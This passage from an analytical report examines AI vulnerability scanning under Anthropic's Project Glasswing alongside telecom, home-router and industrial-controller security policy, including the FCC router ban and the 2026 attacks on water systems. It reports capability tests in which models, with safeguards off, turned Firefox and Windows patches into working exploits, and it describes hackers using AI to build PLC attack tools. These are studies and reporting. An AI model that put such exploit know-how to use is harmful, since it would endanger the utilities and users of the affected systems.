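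All seven programs are open source, and none is an Ericsson, Nokia or Huawei product. They are the 4G and 5G versions of both Open5GS and OpenAirInterface, along with free5GC, SD-Core and eUPF. Open5GS's 4G version accounted for 30 of the flaws.

The flaws all arose because parts of a core network tend to trust messages from one another, as designers assumed that outsiders could never reach them. Operators increasingly run cores in cloud data centres, where a configuration mistake can expose those internal connections. Some of the flaws could crash part of the network. The most serious could let an attacker who had reached the internal connections divert a subscriber's outgoing traffic.

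The researchers then tested two commercial 5G cores and reproduced three flaws. One product had two flaws that could cause outages, and both had the flaw that diverts traffic. One vendor has fixed that flaw, and the other was still working on a fix when the paper came out. The results show that commercial products can share the weaknesses of open-source ones, but a buyer cannot use tests of two unnamed vendors' products to judge whether Ericsson's core is safer than Huawei's.

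On average, the agents took about 12 minutes and 9.8 million tokens to search each program. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing members, that many tokens would cost between about $245 and $1,225, depending on how many the model read and how many it wrote. In a trial on 22 known flaws, the system missed seven, and a quarter of its reports were wrong. People had to check and reproduce each finding before sending it to developers.

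Fixing the flaws took longer. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *ИИ-агенты обнаружили 84 уязвимости в ядрах сетей 4G и 5G*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that developers had fixed 58 of them by 11 August and that 23 catalogued flaws still had no fix. The delay matters beyond university laboratories because working networks and critical infrastructure increasingly use open-source 5G cores, according to *Drishti* (2026), another AI-led audit of such cores. Operators that run them have no vendor such as Ericsson or Nokia to turn to for help.

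University researchers produced these results and needed a famous vendor's help only to test the commercial products. They sorted earlier bug reports with Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to the public. Huawei cannot buy it, but could build a similar system around an open-weight model and run it on its own core.

### Whether better scanning would change a decision

If Ericsson searched all of its base station code with Mythos and fixed everything it found, Huawei's status under the January draft would not change, because it would depend on who owns and controls Huawei. If Huawei did the same with a Chinese model, it still could not get the European certificate from which buyers might learn of the fixes. Where a government judges vendors by ownership, a better scanner gives a European vendor hardly any extra advantage over its Chinese rival, because the law already puts the rival at a disadvantage.

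Better scanning by a Chinese vendor could strengthen the case against it. The January draft treats a duty to report flaws early to the state as a reason for suspicion, and China imposes such a duty. The more flaws Huawei found in equipment installed in Europe, the more the Chinese government might learn about European networks before operators had patched the flaws.

Evidence about code could matter more to the timing. If the deadline depends on the level of risk, an operator could argue that its Huawei base stations had passed a thorough scan and should stay until they wear out. A regulator with a list of serious unfixed flaws could argue for removing them sooner. The draft also provides for measures short of a ban, including blocking remote access and testing hardware and software, with an outside auditor checking the tests. An operator might use a Mythos-class model for such tests if the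 model's terms of access and the operator's supply contract allowed it.

The results could also embarrass the suppliers that gain from a ban. Britain had Huawei's code inspected for a decade and published the findings, but Ericsson and Nokia have had no similar public inspection. One might show that the two companies write much better software than Huawei, as the NCSC believed. If it didn't, replacing Huawei would improve Europe's security less than officials expect, though the legal case for replacing it would not change.

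Scanning is most clearly useful in the years before the equipment is removed. If the Commission published a list early in 2027 and kept the 36-month limit, Huawei components could stay in the key parts of European mobile networks until early 2030. Operators would need Huawei to fix flaws until then, although Huawei would have less to gain from customers who were leaving. The British record is mildly encouraging, since Huawei fixed every flaw that the Banbury staff reported in 2020, the year Britain announced the company's removal.

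## The US ban on new foreign-made home routers

While European governments argued over whether a supplier's home country should count against it, the United States adopted a cruder test for home routers. On 23 March 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all consumer routers produced abroad to its Covered List of equipment that security officials consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before they can be sold in the country. New models on the list cannot get it, so nobody can legally import or sell them. The list has included Huawei and ZTE by name since March 2021, but the router entry applies to any company's foreign-made consumer routers.

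Models that the FCC approved before that day can stay on sale, and the agency said owners could keep any router they had lawfully bought. The ban therefore limits future purchases but does not remove routers already in American homes.

### What counts as a foreign router

A group of agencies convened by the White House made the security judgement and sent its finding to the FCC on 20 March. The law then required the FCC to update the list. The finding, which the FCC (2026) published in full, applies "regardless of the nationality of the producer". It counts any major stage of making a router, including design and development, as production. The ban therefore covers an American company that designs its routers in California and assembles them in Vietnam. On a plain reading, it also covers a company that assembles routers in Ohio that were designed in Taiwan.

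The Covered List entry applies to devices that are meant mainly for home use and that customers can install themselves. The FCC later clarified that it also includes home routers installed by a technician and the combined modem-routers that internet providers supply, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises Guidance on Consumer Grade Routers Added to Covered List*. The agency publishes a list of exempt models but not of banned ones, so makers have to work out whether their own routers are banned.

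Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026) notes that nearly all consumer routers are made abroad, and none is wholly American-made, according to Hively's *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made* (2026). Almost every maker therefore needs an exemption, so in practice the ban works as a licensing system in which officials decide who may launch new models.

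The rule applies to all foreign countries, but lawyers widely understand it as aimed at China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). It is also part of a wider expansion of the FCC's Covered List, which has grown from named suppliers to entire categories of foreign technology (Badgi, *The FCC Covered List*, 2026). The FCC added drones in December 2025 and power inverters and advanced robots in July 2026. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) suggests that the administration has begun to use the list in place of the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules.

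### Who got an exemption

A maker can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval, which lasts up to 18 months. Netgear and Adtran, which supplies internet providers, got the first two for routers only 22 days after the ban. By 9 September the FCC (2026) listed 21 router makers with approvals, among them these:

| Maker | First approval | Approval ends |
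|---|---|---|
| Netgear | 14 April 2026 | 1 October 2027 |
| Adtran | 14 April 2026 | 1 October 2027 |
| eero (owned by Amazon) | 22 April 2026 | 31 October 2027 |
| Nokia | 15 May 2026 | 31 October 2027 |
| SpaceX (Starlink) | 27 July 2026 | 17 January 2028 |
| Zyxel | 14 August 2026 | 3 February 2028 |
| ASUS | 9 September 2026 | 6 March 2028 |

Netgear's approval covers whole product families, while Vantiva's covers a single model. By late November, EnGenius had also received approval and Zyxel had received it for additional products, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*.

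Officials have published the questions that applicants must answer, but not how they weigh the answers or why they approved a particular company. SlashGear's article on the approvals is titled *Some Brands Are Safe From The US' Foreign Router Ban, But No One Seems To Know Why*. The FCC cannot take a product off the list on its own, so a maker that wants an explanation would have to get it from the security departments. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer Routers to Banned Equipment List* (2026) infers that a plan to move production to the United States is a precondition for approval.

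### TP-Link

TP-Link is the best-known maker without an exemption. The agencies named no router brand in their finding, but they cited two news stories about TP-Link as evidence that foreign routers dominate the market. One was a Wall Street Journal article on a possible ban of a Chinese-made router "in Millions of American Homes", and the other reported a criminal antitrust investigation.

In June the Pentagon also put the China-based company TP-Link Technologies on a list of its own, according to TechSpot's *TP-Link's first Wi-Fi 8 router opens for pre-orders September 30*. A different company, TP-Link Systems Inc., speaks for the brand in the United States. In statements collected by TP-Link (2026), it says that it stands behind the security of its products and complies with all American rules. On 6 October it responded to lawsuits by the attorneys general of Florida, Montana, Iowa and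 Nebraska.

The ban began to visibly hurt TP-Link when Wi-Fi 8, the next generation of Wi-Fi, arrived. The company opened pre-orders for its first Wi-Fi 8 router in selected regions on 30 September, with no certain date for the United States. Nokia had held an approval for a Wi-Fi 8 router since May.

*TP-Link Plans $1 Billion US Factory To Beat Ban* (Leong, 2026) reports that TP-Link then offered to invest $1 billion in American manufacturing to win an exemption. On 19 October the company signed a letter of intent with the manufacturer Key Tronic, and a plant in Mississippi could start producing routers in early 2027, according to *TP-Link moves to assemble routers in the US following an import ban* (Holt, 2026). US assembly alone may not be enough, because a router designed abroad still counts as foreign.

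Nine days later the FCC rebuffed TP-Link again, alleging inaccurate documents and routers that transmitted above the permitted power (Hill, 2026, *FCC rebuffs TP-Link again as it attempts to sell Wi-Fi 8 gear*). Neither allegation is about vulnerabilities. In *Should you avoid TP-Link routers?*, Shanklin (2026) had already told shoppers in July that the question was less about the product than about the FCC.

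### Security fixes for banned routers

The ban would have stopped security fixes for most routers already in American homes if the FCC had not made an exception the same day. A maker may normally alter an approved device without applying for a new approval, through what the FCC calls permissive changes. Class I changes, which include many security patches, leave the device performing at least as well as the maker originally reported and usually need no paperwork. Class II changes need test results and the FCC's acceptance. In October 2025 the FCC excluded everything on its Covered List from both kinds of change. Without the exception, makers of foreign routers would therefore have lost the right to patch them when the FCC added those routers to the list five months later.

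The FCC's engineering office waived the exclusion for Class I software updates until 1 March 2027. The technology industry had opposed the March decision, according to The Record's *FCC pushes ban on security updates for foreign-made routers, drones to 2029*. On 8 May the office extended the waiver to at least 1 January 2029 and added Class II software changes (FCC, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver*, 2026).

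The waiver applies to every foreign router that the FCC approved before 23 March, including TP-Link's. It covers updates that reduce harm to consumers, such as patches for vulnerabilities and changes that keep a router working with new operating systems. The office also promised to recommend that the full Commission consider writing the waiver into its rules. When the FCC added robots and power inverters to the list in July, its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) immediately gave them the same terms.

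Router makers needed separate permission to change hardware, because they have to substitute another chip when one runs out. In June the FCC (2026) gave the manufacturer Arcadyan a year to make such changes to routers it already sold, to avoid sudden shortages of broadband equipment. Members of two trade associations for internet providers later got a similar one-year allowance, according to Telecompaper's *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*.

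If the software waiver lapsed in January 2029 and nothing replaced it, TP-Link could still fix a flaw for its customers in Germany or Brazil, but sending the same patch to the same model in Texas would break FCC rules. In American homes, the patch gap would then last until the owner threw the router away. This would affect a large part of the country, since the agencies found that most routers in American homes and businesses came from abroad. The rule is meant to protect American networks, but it would leave them worse protected than those in other countries. That is presumably why the office extended the waiver so quickly and wants to make it permanent. A lapse therefore looks unlikely, but the protection still depends on a temporary waiver.

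The waiver also leaves a less obvious gap for approved makers, because it covers only routers that the FCC approved before 23 March 2026. If Netgear launches a model in 2027 under its conditional approval, and that approval ends that October without renewal, the model might count as listed equipment that the waiver doesn't cover. Officials could easily close this gap, and they may not read their notice so literally. For now, though, buyers of such a router would have a less explicit promise of updates than owners of an old TP-Link.

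The waiver also permits updates without requiring them. A company that can no longer sell new models in a country has less reason to pay engineers to maintain the old ones there, although TP-Link still hopes to return to the US market and so has good reason to keep supporting its routers for now. Many owners also never install the patches that are released, as happened with the Archer AX21.

Banning a vendor but leaving its devices in use creates another problem, because the updates that fix security flaws come from the company officials distrust, and the same channel could deliver something harmful. The FCC accepted that risk. It had little choice with home routers, because nobody else can readily write and deliver patches for a TP-Link router. The US government had been stricter with Huawei in 2020, when it let the general permission to supply patches lapse.

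### The intrusions behind the ban

The agencies' main evidence is three hacking campaigns that the United States attributes to China. They wrote that foreign-produced routers were "directly implicated" in the attacks known as Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon, which targeted American communications, energy, transport and water systems. Attackers took over small routers and sent their traffic through them, so it seemed to come from ordinary homes and offices. The agencies also cited an October 2024 Microsoft report that hackers had used hijacked routers for over a year to guess Microsoft customers' passwords.

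All of this is good evidence that home routers are a weak point, but much weaker evidence that foreign production is the cause. If nearly every router comes from abroad, nearly every hijacked router will too, whatever the quality of foreign firmware. It would be more useful to compare how often attackers take over foreign and American routers of the same age, but that is impossible while no home routers are wholly American.

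Critics also point out that the attackers used American-branded devices and old flaws that owners had never patched. The first point doesn't quite refute the agencies, which classify routers by where a company makes them, so an American brand's router from an Asian factory counts as foreign. But it does suggest that a trusted brand doesn't make a router secure, which matters because American brands were among the first to get exemptions. The second point is harder to answer, because moving production doesn't protect a router whose owner hasn't updated it since 2023. In May 2026 the internet provider Spectrum warned customers about a flaw catalogued in 2023, and TP-Link replied that the flaw affected routers from several brands.

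Of the three, Salt Typhoon is the least relevant to the equipment the ban covers. The US advisory that the agencies cite describes attackers moving through the networks of telecom operators, governments and transport companies, while the router entry covers only equipment meant for homes.

The agencies also warned of "potential built-in backdoors" in their finding. The FCC's announcement quotes this as "a built-in backdoor", omitting "potential". The attacks that the agencies describe in any detail relied on vulnerabilities and altered settings, neither of which requires the manufacturer's help.

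### The ZBT routers

In August 2026, five months after the ban, VulnCheck, the security firm that has tracked Glasswing's results, described hidden remote-access code in Chinese-made ZBT routers. Other companies resell these routers under many brands, and the routers' owners did not know about the code. The finding gave critics of Chinese hardware an example closer to what the agencies feared, because such code is put there deliberately, unlike the careless programming that British inspectors found at Huawei.

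VulnCheck's discovery doesn't show why the code was there. A manufacturer may leave a way in so that its engineers can support devices remotely, and may hide it out of laziness or to keep customers from tampering. It may also do so for a government. The same code would serve any of these purposes, so telling them apart would require internal documents, testimony or a record of who used the access. None of that is public, so nobody has shown that the Chinese state ordered or used the code. The reason matters less to a device's owner, because an outsider who learns how the access works can use it too.

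The case gives some support to both sides. It shows that a buyer can't judge a router by the name on the box. The FCC's application form requires applicants to state who is responsible for a router's firmware and in which country they wrote it, so the FCC could identify a ZBT router sold under another label if its seller applied for a new approval. But the ban leaves older approved models on sale and in use, and the obvious source of a clean update is the company whose firmware contained the code. The case also shows that outside experts can find hidden functions in finished products, as Eoyang argued they would. A government that relied on such inspections could have acted against these routers without banning other companies' products.

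### Whether better firmware would help an applicant

An applicant for conditional approval must provide three kinds of information. The first is its ownership, including every holder of 5 percent or more and the nationality of each board member. The second is its supply chain, including a complete parts list and each component's country of origin. The third is a dated plan for manufacturing in the United States, with planned spending over one to five years and quarterly progress updates.

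None of the questions concerns how secure the router is. Applicants don't have to report how many flaws they have found, how fast they fix them or how long they will support the product. The only question about testing is where it takes place. Officials took their definition of a router from a 2024 National Institute of Standards and Technology document on the cybersecurity that home routers should have, but they didn't ask applicants to meet its recommendations.

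The departments may request further information, so officials could ask about flaws privately, and a maker with a good record might volunteer it. The approvals give no sign that a maker's record on flaws matters. Netgear, which Anthropic did not name as a Project Glasswing partner, was approved a week after the project opened. Eero, which is owned by Amazon, a named partner, was approved eight days after Netgear. No maker could have searched and repaired its firmware with Mythos between the project's opening and these approvals.

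The official reasoning is more consistent if supply is the main worry. The agencies listed two risks, and the first was that a foreign power could disrupt the American economy by cutting off the supply of routers. Domestic factories reduce that risk, but scanning doesn't. The second was cyberattack, which domestic production does much less to prevent. Moving the factory makes tampering on the assembly line harder, but a router made in Mississippi has the same flaws as one made in Asia if both run the same firmware.

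The newer rules for drones suggest that officials value American production most. Since July 2026, a drone maker's conditional approval has had no end date. It stays valid as long as the company keeps to its plan for American production and the government's updated checks on the product raise no concern. If officials apply similar rules to routers, a maker that wants to keep selling in the United States will gain more from spending additional money on an American factory than on finding flaws in its routers.

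## Industrial control equipment

A factory that updates an industrial controller usually has to stop the machines that the controller runs. Some plants can do this only during an annual shutdown (Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger, *You Can't Patch a Running Plant*, 2026). The staff responsible for operations, safety and maintenance must all agree before anyone works on the equipment.

Age makes the problem worse. Some controllers still run firmware from 2009, and a plant may depend on one maker's firmware for 15 to 30 years. Its owner cannot read the source code, install protective software on the controller or switch to another supplier's part when the maker is slow to fix a flaw. The makers of many older machines may have ended support, in which case no fix will come. Solsona Zea and two colleagues work for infraone, which sells security engineering to plants, so they profit when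 customers worry. But researchers at American University also describe utilities that delay updates to avoid interrupting service.

Finding flaws is a smaller part of the work for industrial control equipment than for browsers or telecom networks. Mobile operators aim to install a fix within three days of a flaw's disclosure. A plant that has just had its maintenance shutdown may wait a year to install one, so an equipment maker with the best vulnerability scanner has less to offer its customers.

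### Left out in April, partly admitted by autumn

Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for the computers that run physical equipment, to distinguish them from office IT. None of the partners that Anthropic named when it opened Project Glasswing makes industrial controllers. By May, OT suppliers and their trade groups were complaining at roundtables about their exclusion and pressing for access to Mythos Preview, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout*, which relies on four anonymous sources. One said the people who chose the first members "weren't thinking in those terms". American Water, one of the largest US water utilities, had met the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to discuss Mythos and AI threats more broadly.

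Solsona Zea and colleagues wrote in June, without naming any company, that some of the early members were in industrial automation. This is possible, since Anthropic had kept most members' names secret, but the complaints suggest there were few such members.

The expansion on 2 June addressed part of the complaint. Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had underrepresented power and water, and said that many of the newcomers were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. It did not say whether any of them made controllers.

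Two specialist security companies then announced that they had joined Project Glasswing. Dragos, which sells software that watches industrial networks for intruders, uses Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own products. It also wants to learn how well such models handle the software that plants run, because developers have mostly built and tested AI flaw-finding on office systems. Nozomi Networks, whose chief executive had criticised the June export order, joined in July (Willing, 2026, *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). It plans to use the models on its own monitoring platform. Its technology chief, Moreno Carullo, wrote that critical infrastructure systems were still "missing from the picture" for both Mythos and OpenAI's rival model.

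Both companies sell products that are used alongside the controllers. Fixing a flaw in the monitoring software makes it harder for an intruder to keep operators from seeing what is happening, but it does not fix a flaw in the controller itself.

Rockwell Automation was the first large controller maker to announce access, on 15 September. According to Baystreet.ca's *Rockwell Joins Project Glasswing*, Rockwell's security teams have controlled access to Mythos 5 and are "exploring ways" to find, rank and fix flaws faster. That wording suggests early trials. Three weeks after the announcement, existing Glasswing members, presumably including Rockwell, moved to Anthropic's top access tier.

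Siemens and Schneider Electric do not appear to have said whether they have access. It is also unclear whether ABB and Honeywell do. Anthropic did not name either at launch, but either could be an unnamed member. As with Nokia and Ericsson, the lack of a public statement proves little, because any of these companies could have been scanning its code through Claude Security since August.

### The attacks of 2026

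On 7 April, the day Glasswing opened, six US agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were disrupting industrial controllers made by Rockwell in the United States (FBI, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The disruption had begun by March, and the victims included local governments, water systems and energy companies. A few victims lost money or had to interrupt operations. The agencies thought the attacks had probably increased because of Iran's fighting with the United States and Israel.

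The hackers altered the programs that controllers run and the readings on operators' screens. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a system could become dangerous without anyone noticing. At one American site, the altered program overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

A similar campaign in November 2023 had affected at least 75 devices made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. The agencies attributed it to a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

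On 22 July the agencies added Schneider Electric and Siemens to the list of targeted makers and warned that attackers might be targeting other brands too. The agencies judged that the attackers were going after whatever they could reach. If so, switching between these brands would give a buyer little protection.

Four days later, hackers attacked more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Braham's water plant went offline and the city asked residents to use as little water as possible. The town relied on its water tower, according to *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026). Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, but staff ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept services running after the attack affected their automated controls, though Maple Plain declared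 a local emergency.

At least seven states reported such attacks that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and some systems lost water pressure or flooded. The security firm Avertium identifies the targets as Rockwell's MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers. The attackers changed passwords and network settings, which left utilities unable to control their equipment. Michigan later disclosed attacks on nine of its water systems but reported no harm to public health, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. The four Minnesota cities also said their drinking water remained safe.

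Who carried out the Minnesota attack is less certain than in the spring cases. Several officials said US intelligence agencies thought Iran was the likely culprit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). As of 4 August, the federal government had not officially confirmed this, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

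On 19 August five agencies issued a separate warning, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Hackers were using AI to write attack programs for Siemens programmable logic controllers (PLCs) from public information and disguising the programs as ordinary monitoring tools. The targets ranged from the old S7-200 series to the S7-1500, including models that handle safety functions. Manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings were the most targeted sectors.

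The agencies named neither the hackers nor the AI model. They thought the hackers were probably studying particular sites and testing their tools in preparation for later disruption. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

### What a better scanner could have prevented

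| Maker | Controllers targeted in 2026 | Public word on access to Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Rockwell Automation (United States) | CompactLogix, Micro850, MicroLogix | Joined Glasswing on 15 September |
| Siemens (Germany) | S7 series | None known |
| Schneider Electric (France) | Modicon M340 | None known |

Rockwell got access five months after the first warning about its controllers and seven weeks after the Minnesota attacks. The advisories give little evidence that earlier access would have protected the towns that were attacked.

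In the Iranian-linked campaign, the hackers reached controllers that were connected directly to the internet and badly configured by their owners. The Minnesota attackers also reached controllers directly over the internet, according to early reports. In the Siemens case, the agencies described devices with default passwords or barely any protection, and outdated software with known flaws. The August advisory describes what attackers can now do with old vulnerabilities and, as the consultancy 1898 & Co. points out, names no new ones.

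A town can disconnect a controller from the internet or change its password without using a restricted model or waiting for the maker. The difficulty is often that owners don't know they need to. Many leave the work to outside contractors, who may have set up remote access for their own convenience, and the agencies warned that these owners may not realise their controllers are exposed. Some experts also told the University of Minnesota centre that funding for water systems was not keeping pace with the threat.

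Software flaws did matter in at least one case. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* describes a critical flaw in Rockwell's Logix controllers, catalogued in 2021, that lets an intruder bypass authentication. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of exploited flaws in March 2026 after confirming that Iranian-linked hackers had used it. Rockwell has no patch for it. Mythos could not have helped by discovering the flaw, because Rockwell had known about it for five years.

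It might have helped with the repair. Anthropic says its model can rebuild old software, and a maker could use it to work on a fix that its engineers had found too expensive. But some weaknesses come from the original design, and correcting them may require a new generation of controllers. Owners would then have to buy them and stop their plants to install them. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, raised a more immediate problem when she told Nextgov/FCW that organisations need to decide where to start once they get access.

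The August warning also weakens the case for protecting plants by restricting models. Hackers who combine published flaws with public software probably don't need a Mythos-class model, and ordinary coding models were good enough to help them. The agencies said AI had greatly reduced the skill and time needed to make such tools. Keeping Mythos from hackers may still stop them from finding new flaws in controllers, but it won't protect a pump that anyone can access with a default password.

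### Could the market split in two?

European, American and Japanese companies dominate the worldwide market for industrial controllers, whereas Chinese companies lead in mobile networks and the United States is trying to push them out. Chinese controller makers such as Inovance and SUPCON are growing, but mostly at home, where Siemens is also an established supplier. Worldwide market shares therefore understate how much choice a Chinese factory has.

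Few American or European plants have a Chinese controller supplier, so few would switch away from one if Mythos made Rockwell's controllers visibly safer. The advantage would matter more in countries where Western and Chinese makers compete to supply new factories. Even there, the Chinese maker's lower price might well outweigh it, particularly if the buyer has no way to check the security claim.

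Unequal scanning seems more likely to worry customers in China. A Chinese chemical plant with Rockwell controllers would depend on equipment that its maker can examine with a tool no Chinese company may use. Rockwell would learn of a flaw first, and the plant would have to trust Rockwell to report it and send a fix. Chinese officials might also fear that American agencies would learn of the flaw before the plant did. One precedent is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges through their Siemens controllers and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel.

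Export law also gives Chinese companies a reason to distrust American equipment. An American maker that gives firmware only to customers with a support contract, instead of posting it publicly, might need a licence to send a patch to a Chinese company on the US Entity List. That company would then have a good reason to buy its next controllers from a Chinese supplier, even one that finds fewer of the flaws in its own products.

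No buyer or regulator appears to have publicly cited unequal AI scanning as a reason to change controller suppliers. Governments are already dividing the market for other reasons. The FCC has listed foreign power inverters, the EU has drafted supplier checks for energy, and China has a long-standing policy of replacing foreign technology. If two supply chains emerge, it will be hard to tell how much unequal scanning contributed.

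A split would also take a long time. Controllers from different makers use different programming tools, so a plant that switches has to rewrite and retest its control program and retrain the engineers who maintain it. Most owners will do that only when they are replacing the machinery anyway. A lead in scanning that lasts a year or two might affect some orders for new plants, but it would have little effect on equipment already installed.

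### A wave of fixes that plants cannot install

Solsona Zea and colleagues expect the makers with early access to release many critical firmware patches at about the same time, for devices that nobody can take offline. If they are right, those makers' customers could be worse off for a while than the customers of makers that did not search for vulnerabilities.

Under the usual 90-day limit on keeping a flaw secret, a flaw found on 1 January would be public by 1 April. A refinery that waits for its yearly maintenance stop in October to install a fix would then run for six months with a publicly known flaw. A Chinese controller with just as many flaws might have far fewer of them in the public catalogue.

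Those undiscovered flaws remain, however, and attackers are getting better tools for finding them. If a maker doesn't look for the flaws, its customers are safe only until somebody else finds them. Looking also lets the maker correct new products before selling them, and the benefit grows as plants replace old equipment.

Makers have some control over the timing. They can hold back details when no attacker seems to know of a flaw, group their patches, and publish temporary protections for plants that have to wait to install them. No schedule would suit every plant, because annual shutdowns fall at different times. The longer a maker waits, the more people inside the company know about flaws that its customers don't.

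The danger of a published flaw also depends on whether an attacker can reach the controller. A controller on a well-isolated network can run with an old flaw for years without trouble. Solsona Zea and colleagues warn that this isolation is disappearing because plants increasingly share login systems, remote access and backups with the company's offices. They recommend separating the networks and closing permanent remote connections, which protects against undiscovered flaws as well as published ones.

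There is no public sign yet of such a wave in controllers. Rockwell joined Glasswing only in September, and VulnCheck has seen attackers use hardly any of the program's findings anywhere. The American towns hit in July were vulnerable for simpler reasons, and similar towns would probably be the last to install new patches. If Rockwell does publish several hundred fixes, a large refinery may be able to schedule them for its next shutdown, but a small water utility that relies on a visiting contractor may not know which of its controllers need them.

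## What published patches reveal to excluded states

When a router maker sends a fix to all its customers, the fix also reaches China, Russia and Iran, where it can be studied to find the flaw. Restricting access to Mythos therefore only delays excluded states in learning about flaws in Western equipment, and the delay ends for any flaw once the maker releases a patch. A town that never updates its pump controller is then exposed to everyone who has studied the update, including people in countries that cannot use Mythos.

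Attackers compare a program before and after a fix to find the flaw, a technique called patch diffing, and then attack machines that still lack the fix. In 2008 David Brumley and three colleagues showed that software could automate much of this work by generating attacks from Microsoft's patches for five programs. In 2017 the WannaCry worm locked computers around the world that lacked a patch Microsoft had released 59 days earlier. Its makers, whom the United States and Britain identified as North Korean, didn't need to study the patch, because someone had leaked an attack tool, reportedly built by the National Security Agency, a month before the attack.

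### Working backwards from a fix

Turning a patch into an attack used to take experts days or weeks. In 2020 the security firm Mandiant looked at 25 flaws and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (June 2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested how much of that time an AI model would save. They work for Anthropic and were testing their own company's products.

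The experiment began with 18 fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a fix appears in the source code before it reaches users. For these fixes, the median gap was 19 days. Each model received the changed code, the name of the component and Mozilla's severity rating. The models had no internet access and did not see the advisory or the original bug report.

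The second set consisted of 21 fixes to the core of Windows from January and February 2026. Microsoft keeps its source code secret, so the models had to work from the finished software and a short public advisory. In both sets, a model first had to crash the unpatched version, to show that it had found the flaw, and then turn the crash into a working exploit. Every model got three tries at each flaw, with Anthropic's safeguards switched off.

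| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 (on public sale) |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crash | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox: working exploit | 8 | 2 |
| Windows: crash | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows: working exploit | 8 | 0 |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. It produced its first Windows crash in 31 minutes and all 18 in six hours, for about $2,200 in model fees. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each wrote one Firefox exploit, but only Mythos Preview wrote any for Windows.

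Opus 4.8 found nearly as many flaws as Mythos Preview but was much less able to exploit them. This fits Epoch AI's finding that Mythos's lead is largest in exploiting flaws. A state with a model as good as Opus 4.8 would learn most of what a patch reveals but would still need skilled people to build the attack. China and Russia have such people. Vetted access therefore probably does more to keep cheap exploits from criminals and smaller states than from large intelligence services, for which $2,000 was not an obstacle.

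Xiao and colleagues tested only the writing of exploits, but a real attacker also has to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox exploits ran against one component outside the full browser, and the Windows flaws were useful only to an attacker who already had access to the machine. None of the 39 fixes was for a router, a base station or an industrial controller. The Windows result is still more relevant to equipment makers than the Firefox result, because most of them, like Microsoft, keep their source code secret.

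In February, Pu, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, had reported a similar result with ordinary commercial models in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026). They tested the models on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many routers run. Security researchers had already shown that all 100 were exploitable. Given only the fix, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max made the unpatched kernel crash in 56 cases. The average attempt, including failures, cost $4 and took 19 minutes. Retrying the failures until no more succeeded raised the total to 64. The model did about as well on flaws reported after its training data ended, so it was not simply remembering published attacks.

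Pu and colleagues counted crashes and did not test working attacks. They checked the main run by hand because the model sometimes passed by causing a crash some other way. Their result still shows that by early 2026 a student could afford the step that used to need a specialist.

### The Rejetto file server

Horizon3, a security company and Glasswing member, used Mythos to find a critical flaw in Rejetto HFS, a free program for sharing files from a computer. The flaw could let an outsider take full control of the server. The developers fixed it in July 2026, and the public vulnerability catalogue described its cause on 13 July, according to *CVE-2026-61500* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute. From then on, anyone could have learned of the flaw by reading the description or studying the fix.

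Horizon3's list of its own research, *Disclosures*, dates the company's detailed account of the flaw to 30 September, 79 days later. VulnCheck saw attacks from the next day, according to 三村's *Horizon3、Claude Mythosを使いRejetto HFSの重大な脆弱性 CVE-2026-61500を発見* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Rejetto HFS CVE-2026-61500 Under Active Exploitation* (2026) told administrators to upgrade to version 3.2.1 or later.

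The timing suggests that the attackers learned more from Horizon3's account than from the patch. Nobody is known to have used the flaw in the 79 days when only the fix and a short description were public. However, security firms can spot attacks more easily once they know what they look like, so VulnCheck might have missed earlier ones. Few attackers may have thought a free file-sharing program worth studying until Horizon3 drew attention to it.

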